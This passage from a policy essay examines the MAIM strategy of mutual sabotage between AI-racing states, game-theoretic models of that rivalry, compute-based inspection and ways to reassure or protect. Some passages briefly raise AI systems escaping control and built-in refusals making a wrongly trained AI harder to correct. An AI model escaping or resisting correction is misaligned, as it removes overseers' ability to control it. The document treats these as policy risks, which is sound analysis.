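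Abecassis reports evidence that sabotage may be unreliable. Stuxnet probably damaged only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have affected. In two tabletop exercises about AI competition, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects, but both sides continued at a slower pace. Abecassis had not seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development, but acknowledges that the sample is small.

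Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM could be useful without stopping every project. Threats aimed at an intelligence recursion might persuade a state to choose safer methods. A state that expected sabotage would have to spend money on protection, leaving less for research. If it kept hardening its project and refused to negotiate, its rivals would have clearer evidence of its intentions before considering stronger measures.

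This shows that sabotage could slow a determined state and perhaps change how it develops AI, but not that it would deter one from seeking superintelligence. Abecassis mentions, in MAIM's favor, that leaders are often cautious, so a high chance of losing an enormous investment might stop them even if the gamble looked worthwhile on paper. But leaders who believe their country's survival is at stake are the least likely to be cautious.

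Treating protection as evidence of hostility can also be a mistake, because a company might harden a data centre against criminals, terrorists or an enemy that had already threatened it. Mazarr recommends concealing, dispersing and defending AI infrastructure to discourage attacks. If one government followed this advice while its rival followed the reasoning behind MAIM, the rival could see purely defensive work as preparation for a bid for dominance.

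### Retaliation and attribution

Wildeford and Delaney's doubts about retaliation apply to two different situations. In one, a state has been attacked and wants to hit back, so it needs weapons that survive. Hendrycks and Khoja have a good reply, which is that MAIM does not depend on this. The threatened state disrupts its rival's project because the project looks dangerous, without needing to wait for an attack. A reader who defended MAIM in the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's article added that sabotaging one country's project would not usually prevent that country from sabotaging the other's.

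The other situation concerns the target's response to sabotage, and the reply misses the point there. Although MAIM may not need retaliation to work, fear of retaliation can prevent it from working. A state with secure nuclear forces could announce that it would respond severely to any serious attack on its data centres. MAD would then protect the projects that MAIM's advocates want to keep vulnerable. The same commenter called such a threat "effective hardening", since it could protect a project as effectively as concrete, and thought it a plausible but destabilising option.

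Wildeford and Delaney warn that a state might not know who was responsible for an attack carried out by AI systems. This is a real danger, but MAIM concerns attacks on AI projects, which people or ordinary computer programs could carry out. Hendrycks and Khoja are also right that an anonymous saboteur can discourage a project, because a developer that expects its training runs to keep failing has less reason to start one, whoever causes the failures.

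However, anonymity interferes with the escalation ladder. Early sabotage works as a warning only if the target recognises it as sabotage and knows which government was responsible. A spoiled training run could look like a software fault, or the United States might blame China for something Russia did and retaliate against the wrong country.

### Root's model of mutual sabotage

Root's game-theoretic model, published in June 2026, shows why two states might keep sabotaging each other even though both would prefer to stop. It begins with a Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but each state does better by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does, so both choose it. This table uses invented payoffs with the same structure, and its last column adds a shared loss of 2, from accidents or misuse, whenever either state chooses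 sabotage.

| First state's choice | Second state's choice | First state's payoff | Payoff with a shared danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Sabotage | Cooperate | 4 | 2 |
| Cooperate | Sabotage | 0 | −2 |
| Sabotage | Sabotage | 1 | −1 |

Without the shared danger, sabotage is better for the first state by 1 point, whatever the other state does. With the danger, cooperation is better if the other state cooperates, but sabotage is still better if the other state chooses sabotage. Game theorists call this second game a Stag Hunt. It has two stable outcomes, and the players reach the better one only if they trust each other enough.

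Root makes the original game more realistic in several steps. Adding "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce intensifies competition, and so does adding the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Letting the states play repeatedly also makes matters worse, which is surprising because rivals often cooperate more when each can punish the other later. One possible reason is that a breakthrough could end the game, which weakens the threat of later punishment. Only the shared dangers that Root adds last, like the one in the table, could create conditions for cooperation.

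The online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* applies the same two games to nuclear weapons. Suppose a state loses 1 by building them but can take 2 from its rival if it builds alone. The lone builder then gains 1 and its rival loses 2. If both build, each loses 1, and if neither does, nobody gains or loses. Whatever its rival does, each state is better off building, so the arms race is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Under certain assumptions, however, the decision to use the weapons is a Stag Hunt. The attacked state can still launch a second strike, which makes attacking worse for the attacker than peace, so neither state wants to attack if it expects the other to hold back.

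For MAIM to work, its threats must make a bid for superintelligence less attractive than restraint, as the threat of retaliation does for a nuclear attack. In Root's basic game the threats fail, and both states carry out the sabotage. That outcome looks more like the tabletop exercises Abecassis describes than like MAD, in which success means that nobody fires. The result depends on the payoffs, and a government that feared retaliation more than Root assumes might choose differently.

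Continual sabotage might not last either. A reader commenting on Delaney's review expected the two countries to exchange cyberattacks for several years while both kept making progress. This would end once dangerous models became cheap enough to train in secret. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a run that cost $1 billion today would cost about $4 million in five years. A rival could then complete a project before anyone knew where to attack.

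### Should AI policy use nuclear comparisons at all?

Rebecca Gibbons thinks nuclear analogies have misled AI policy more than they have helped it. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), she observes that writers have compared AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution and contact with extraterrestrials, but that the nuclear comparison has become the most common. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI. In February 2025 Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

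Gibbons concentrates on command and control, the meaning of safety, and the Manhattan Project as a model for policy. The American president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. The heads of a few AI companies also make decisions that could affect millions of people, but they do so by releasing products. Any harm would come later, when other people used those products to design biological weapons or attack infrastructure, for example. Nuclear policy has no equivalent of selling the public a powerful technology that can be improved.

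MAIM also has a weakness because its threats are addressed to governments, while in the United States a private company could decide to start an intelligence recursion. A Chinese warning to Washington would restrain that company only if the US government knew about the project and had the power and the will to stop it. Cold War leaders did not have this problem, because their governments controlled the nuclear missiles.

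Gibbons still finds the nuclear comparison useful where it draws attention to the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. Some nuclear-armed states require more than one person to authorise a launch, and members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first. People who worry about the power of AI executives can learn from the arguments for such limits even if they don't think AI is like a nuclear weapon.

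The comparison between MAD and MAIM is most defensible when it is used to isolate a particular mechanism and check whether AI has the same one. Nuclear strategists learned that leaders can safely wait when their ability to respond will survive an attack. AI policymakers can ask what would give leaders the same confidence, even if the answer doesn't involve retaliation. Frelinger and Mueller, who reject the idea of an all-out race, draw on the Cold War in this way when they argue for AI systems that could survive an attack.

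A looser comparison can support conflicting policies. Someone who thinks of the Manhattan Project may conclude that the United States should race to build superintelligence first, while someone who thinks of mutual assured destruction may conclude that such a race would invite attack. Both start from the claim that AI is like nuclear weapons, so they need evidence about AI to decide which of them is right.

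## Inspection, restraint and protection as ways to reduce the pressure

Nuclear rivals made their contest safer partly by opening some facilities to inspectors, accepting limits on their weapons and protecting the forces they would need to retaliate. Writers on AI have proposed a counterpart to each practice. Inspection would let a government see how far its rival had progressed, so it would have less reason to attack based on a guess. Restraint would make a rival's finished AI less frightening, and protection would make an attack on an AI project less likely to succeed.

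### Counting uranium and counting computation

The IAEA keeps track of nuclear material much as a bank keeps track of money. If a plant begins the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships out 30, it should end the year with 110. If inspectors measure only 107, they have to find out whether the other three are stuck in the pipes, are a measurement error or have been taken to make a bomb. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has opened a container.

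The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for a first bomb. Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, which fits Grossi's figure of as many as ten bombs. Accounting for material gives less assurance at very large plants. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure it only to within 1%, the loss of 80 kilograms might not show up in the accounts, so inspectors also rely on cameras and seals.

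An AI inspectorate would probably measure computation. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) sketches an agreement that would let the United States and China keep developing AI but require them to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. Laboratories, cloud companies and owners of large computing clusters would have to keep tamper-evident records of how they used their chips. A jointly run secretariat would compare those records with an inventory of chips and ask for access if they did not match. Future chips might use cryptography to verify how they had been used without revealing the training method.

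Such records would have to be nearly complete. By Parshall's estimate, a run of 10²⁷ calculations takes 20,000 H100 chips two years, or 40,000 chip-years. As a rough calculation, if a country has the equivalent of a million H100s and its records account for 95% of their time, the missing 5% amounts to 50,000 chip-years each year, which is enough for one secret run of that size. To keep the missing time below 40,000 chip-years a year, the records would have to cover more than 96%.

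That standard would also keep rising. If training methods improve threefold a year, the same result will take only about 4,400 chip-years in two years' time, and the records would have to cover more than 99.5%. The amount of plutonium in a bomb does not shrink like this. An inspector who doubts a plutonium figure can weigh the plutonium again, but nobody can go back and measure what a chip did last month, so inspectors would depend entirely on records made at the time.

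### Why inspection may reveal too much

Inspectors who can tell whether a state is cheating may also learn where it is weak. Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap*, take this trade-off between transparency and security from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who use it to explain why arms control is so rare. Each side will still suspect the other if inspectors see too little, but letting them see too much may be more dangerous than the arms race.

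The talks on banning nuclear tests ran into this problem. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and a visit to check also gave the visitors a chance to spy. Daley recounts that in early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, not a technical calculation. The treaty the two sides signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the only kind that needed such intrusive checks.

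Experts could not settle the number of inspections, partly because people could disagree about what chance of detection was enough. If 50 unexplained tremors occurred in a year and five were secret tests, three inspections chosen at random would have a 28% chance of catching at least one, and seven would have a 55% chance. A determined opponent of the treaty could reject either figure as too low, while a supporter could argue that either was enough to deter cheating.

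Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI makes the trade-off much worse. They say the trade-off depends on whether outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses of a technology and on how widely a state uses it. Nuclear technology has its own facilities, so an inspector in a power station learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. AI runs throughout the economy and the armed forces, often as the same software. To check what a model is for, inspectors might need its algorithms, its training data and details of how the army uses it. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone" for arms control and think an "IAEA for AI" would fail there.

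One proposal is for leading states and companies to form a cartel that keeps military AI recognisably separate from civilian AI. Members might put digital watermarks in military systems or run them on distinct hardware. Rockets provide a precedent. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in similar ways, but by the 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos while the launchers stayed above ground. Governments did this for military and engineering reasons, but it also made the two easy to tell apart.

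A cartel could help with AI-guided drones and missiles, the systems Vaynman and Volpe are mostly concerned with, but it would do less about a secret bid for superintelligence. A government that wanted to conceal a military system could leave the watermark off, and an AI that designs its own successors might have no military use until it was finished.

Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to work, but they think a superintelligence project is an exception. It would need the largest data centres, which rivals can already see, and no economy would depend on it until it succeeded. A state could reduce the risk to its secrets by keeping such training away from the computers that run its military AI. The argument was stronger when superintelligence seemed to need a special project. If ordinary companies approach it on the same machines they use to serve customers,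 the project is no longer separate from the economy. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would be harder if training were spread over many sites or needed much less computation.

They have another reason for optimism, which is that inspection could be far from perfect and still work. They see the race as a trust dilemma, another name for the Stag Hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one left behind gets nothing. Let q be the chance that the other state is holding back. Restraint is then better if

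10q > 2q + (1 − q),

which is true once q exceeds 11%. Even poor inspection could provide that much confidence. But the result depends on how little a state gains by racing alone. If it gained 9 instead of 2, q would have to exceed 50%, and if it gained 10 or more, no inspection would be good enough. The disagreement over inspection therefore goes back to the disagreement over the prize. Katzke and Futerman keep the prize low because they expect a lone racer to risk war, loss of control and the end of its own democracy.

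Daley is less hopeful that the leading state would want to take part. Mutual warning appeals to states that expect any lead to be small and temporary. A state that expects its lead to become a lasting monopoly would lose by warning its rival, so inspection may be hardest to arrange when an attack is most tempting.

Daley also argues that solving one verification problem can make another worse. Better AI would find more signs of cheating in a set of computer records, but it would also extract more secrets from them. A government that realised this would want to share less, which would leave more doubt about whether it was complying. Opponents of the agreement at home could use that doubt to demand still more access.

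### Promises about power a state does not yet have

Inspection can show that a rival is behind schedule, but it does little to reassure a state whose rival is ahead. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could persuade others that it would not use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival. Any such assurance has to overcome the commitment problem.

The United States could try to show peaceful intent through costly signals, which are actions an aggressive government would be unwilling to copy. Spending a large sum would not work, because an aggressive government would gladly spend it too, having even more to gain from avoiding an attack until it was dominant. A bill that the country will owe in future whatever it does fails for the same reason. The signal works only if the loss depends on what the United States does later. For example, a leader who makes a public promise will lose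 reputation by breaking it, and a country that hands over a deposit can lose it by misbehaving.

In Patell and Guest's model, such a penalty restrains an aggressive government only if it at least equals the gain from dominance. AI could make that gain enormous and today's penalties trivial, which they call the power shift problem. A deposit worth 5% of the American economy would be worth only 0.5% if AI made the economy ten times larger. Other countries might no longer be able to punish a dominant state, and American voters might not mind if their president broke a promise to an enemy.

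Intentions can change as well, which they call the type shift problem. Elections bring in new leaders, and the prospect of overwhelming power may change the old ones. Let p be the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive, c the cost of a preventive war to its rival and V the rival's loss if the government does use its advantage. The rival holds back only if

p ≤ c / V.

If domination would be ten times as bad as war, a 10% chance that a government will turn aggressive is enough to make its rival attack. A government with a 2% chance of turning aggressive each year would pass 10% in the sixth year, even if its original promise was sincere.

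These figures assume that the rival is sure the United States will get a decisive advantage. If the rival puts the chance at only one in five, it can tolerate a 50% chance that the United States would abuse that advantage. Patell and Guest therefore think restraint is much more practical than it first appears. A signal of restraint only has to keep the rival's fear below the point at which it would attack, and it may need to last only until the rival catches up.

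Foreclosure guarantees are more ambitious. They would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to use AI for domination, whatever its leaders later wanted. Developers might build systems without the necessary abilities, or systems that refused to design certain weapons even when the government asked. Nobody can yet make AI refuse requests reliably. A rival would also need to know that no hidden system lacked the safeguard, so it would still have to search for secret data centres.

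An AI system that refused to design weapons might still help with ordinary research that militaries later use. Each system would also have to refuse to help build any successor that lacked the same guarantee. This refusal could make it much harder to correct an AI that had learned the wrong goals, so a measure meant to reassure foreign governments might increase the risk of losing control of AI.

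Patell and Guest also suggest smaller measures that the United States could begin now and combine. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how a model should behave. Congress could demand a say before any first strike, though the wording would matter. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is expected to last, more than a week. A sudden attack by autonomous weapons might not meet that definition. Announcing special rules for AI weapons could also backfire by suggesting that such weapons were coming.

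The most practical deposit proposed is a large number of American AI chips kept in another country. American companies could use them remotely, while the host would hold something valuable that it could seize or destroy if the United States broke its word. But a dominant United States might take the chips back by force, and few American politicians would agree to put them there.

The proposals mainly concern the government, although private companies build the most capable American systems. Patell and Guest reply that the government may buy those systems, and that rivals may not distinguish much between the companies and the government. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as part of American state power.

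### Protecting AI projects and the societies around them

If a government cannot reassure its rival, it can try to make an attack look pointless. Mueller identifies three approaches a state can take to avert an attack on its AI projects: protecting them, threatening to retaliate, and reassuring its rival and rewarding it for holding back.

Protection includes hiding sites, strengthening them, intercepting attacks and keeping spare capacity, perhaps in allied countries. These measures don't depend on anyone believing a threat. But the defending state pays for most of them in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever is left exposed. In the earlier example of a covert operation with a 5% chance of success, protection would have to cut that chance below 2% to make the operation not worth trying.

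Mueller counts striking a rival's weapons before it can use them as a form of protection. A government might damage a rival's cyberweapons to keep its own data centres safe, and so start the conflict it was trying to prevent.

Retaliation can cost less than protecting everything, since the United States and China already have powerful armed forces. But destroying the attacker's AI projects in return might be too mild a punishment, because a state that was losing the race might willingly sacrifice its own data centres to destroy the leader's. Harsher threats are less believable as a response to a small attack, and they require knowing who was responsible. In the covert example, better ways of identifying the attacker could deter the attack by raising its expected cost from 0.2 to more than 0.5, even with no extra protection for the data centre.

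Reassurance is meant to make peace more attractive. Mueller's examples include joint research between American and Chinese companies and openness about American aims. He warns that reputations change slowly and that a rival will trust actions more than words, so a country racing hard for AGI will struggle to look harmless. Rewards work best when they continue for as long as the other side behaves well.

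Frelinger and Mueller propose a broader strategy built around protection, called AGI Rideout. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means surviving it with enough left to respond. AGI Rideout would make American AI more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons as they appeared. Its priority is to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, however it develops, and to keep as many options as possible open afterwards. It does not aim to win the race or slow it down.

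In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium" that would protect society as a whole. The two countries would promise not to attack each other's AI development, and the United States would improve its intelligence on rival programmes and keep investing so that it did not fall decisively behind. Most of the effort would go into better cybersecurity, stronger power grids and other infrastructure, disaster recovery, and practice at working when systems fail.

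This wider protection weakens the case for striking first, because it makes an attack on AI projects less useful and reduces the harm a rival's AI could do. A country that can keep its hospitals and water supply running through a cyberattack has less to fear from a rival with better hackers. The same preparations help against terrorists and AI systems that escape control, which Mazarr considers more likely dangers than a sudden bid for world domination. The weakest part of the plan is the call for continued investment. If both countries spend whatever they think they need to avoid falling behind, the result may be hard to distinguish from a race.

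### Where the remedies conflict

A government cannot adopt all these measures at full strength, because some of them undo others.

| Measure | Premise it weakens | What it may make worse |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres | Progress is hidden | Shows an attacker what to hit and when |
| Building limits into AI systems | The harm would be intolerable | Makes a faulty AI harder to correct |
| Dispersing or hardening AI projects | An attack would work | Hides progress and alarms the rival |
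| Threatening retaliation | An attack costs less than the harm | Requires offensive forces that frighten the rival |

The first conflict is the most awkward for arms control, because information that reassures a rival can also help it attack. If a state declares that a giant training run will begin in March, its rival is reassured that nothing decisive has happened yet, but also learns where the run will take place and how much time is left to stop it. Israel's raids on Osirak and al Kibar depended on good information about the sites. A state may therefore refuse inspection until it has protected its project, while its rival refuses to accept that protection without inspection.

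Protection and inspection are partly compatible, because a site can be strengthened without being hidden. Inspectors can still receive records from an underground data centre and count its chips. Dispersal makes inspection harder, since small sites are hard to find and each one adds to the number that inspectors have to check. A government that wanted to protect its AI without alarming anyone would do better to strengthen a few declared sites than to scatter the work among many secret ones.

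That would not satisfy MAIM's advocates, who want the projects themselves to remain vulnerable to attack. If nobody could damage a project, a rival could no longer be sure of stopping a bid for dominance, and it would lose its leverage to demand inspections.

The RAND authors want less vulnerability because an easy target is tempting to attack in a crisis, particularly when neither side can tell how close the other is to success. Mazarr, who expects gradual progress, sees little need to keep the means of a sudden attack. Mueller lists deliberate vulnerability among the ways to reassure a rival, but doubts it would be easy to arrange. The American AI sector is large, has much spare capacity and belongs mostly to private companies, which would have to agree to leave themselves exposed to a foreign government and to anyone else who wanted to harm them.

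The two approaches differ even on where to put data centres. MAIM's plan would put large sites far from cities, but Mueller notes that a state can make retaliation more believable by placing likely targets near civilians. That might make an attack unthinkable, but if it failed, the harm to civilians would be terrible.

Both sides appeal to nuclear history, but protecting an AI project differs somewhat from protecting a second strike. A submarine that survives an attack does not usually help its owner destroy the other side's submarines, but a protected AI project may keep growing until the other side cannot counter it. If that fear is justified, the RAND approach could remove a rival's last chance to act. However, nuclear deterrence seems likely to survive a rival's superintelligence between states with large and well-hidden arsenals. If it does, MAIM would keep data centres exposed to prevent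 a danger that nuclear submarines already guard against.

It is therefore sensible to begin with protection that does not shield AI projects. Quieter submarines, spare command centres and a power grid that hackers cannot bring down would all make a country less vulnerable to a rival's AI. MAIM's advocates have no obvious reason to object to these measures, which would leave every training run as exposed to attack as before. But a government that expected superintelligence to defeat all such defences would still want to be able to stop its rival's project first.
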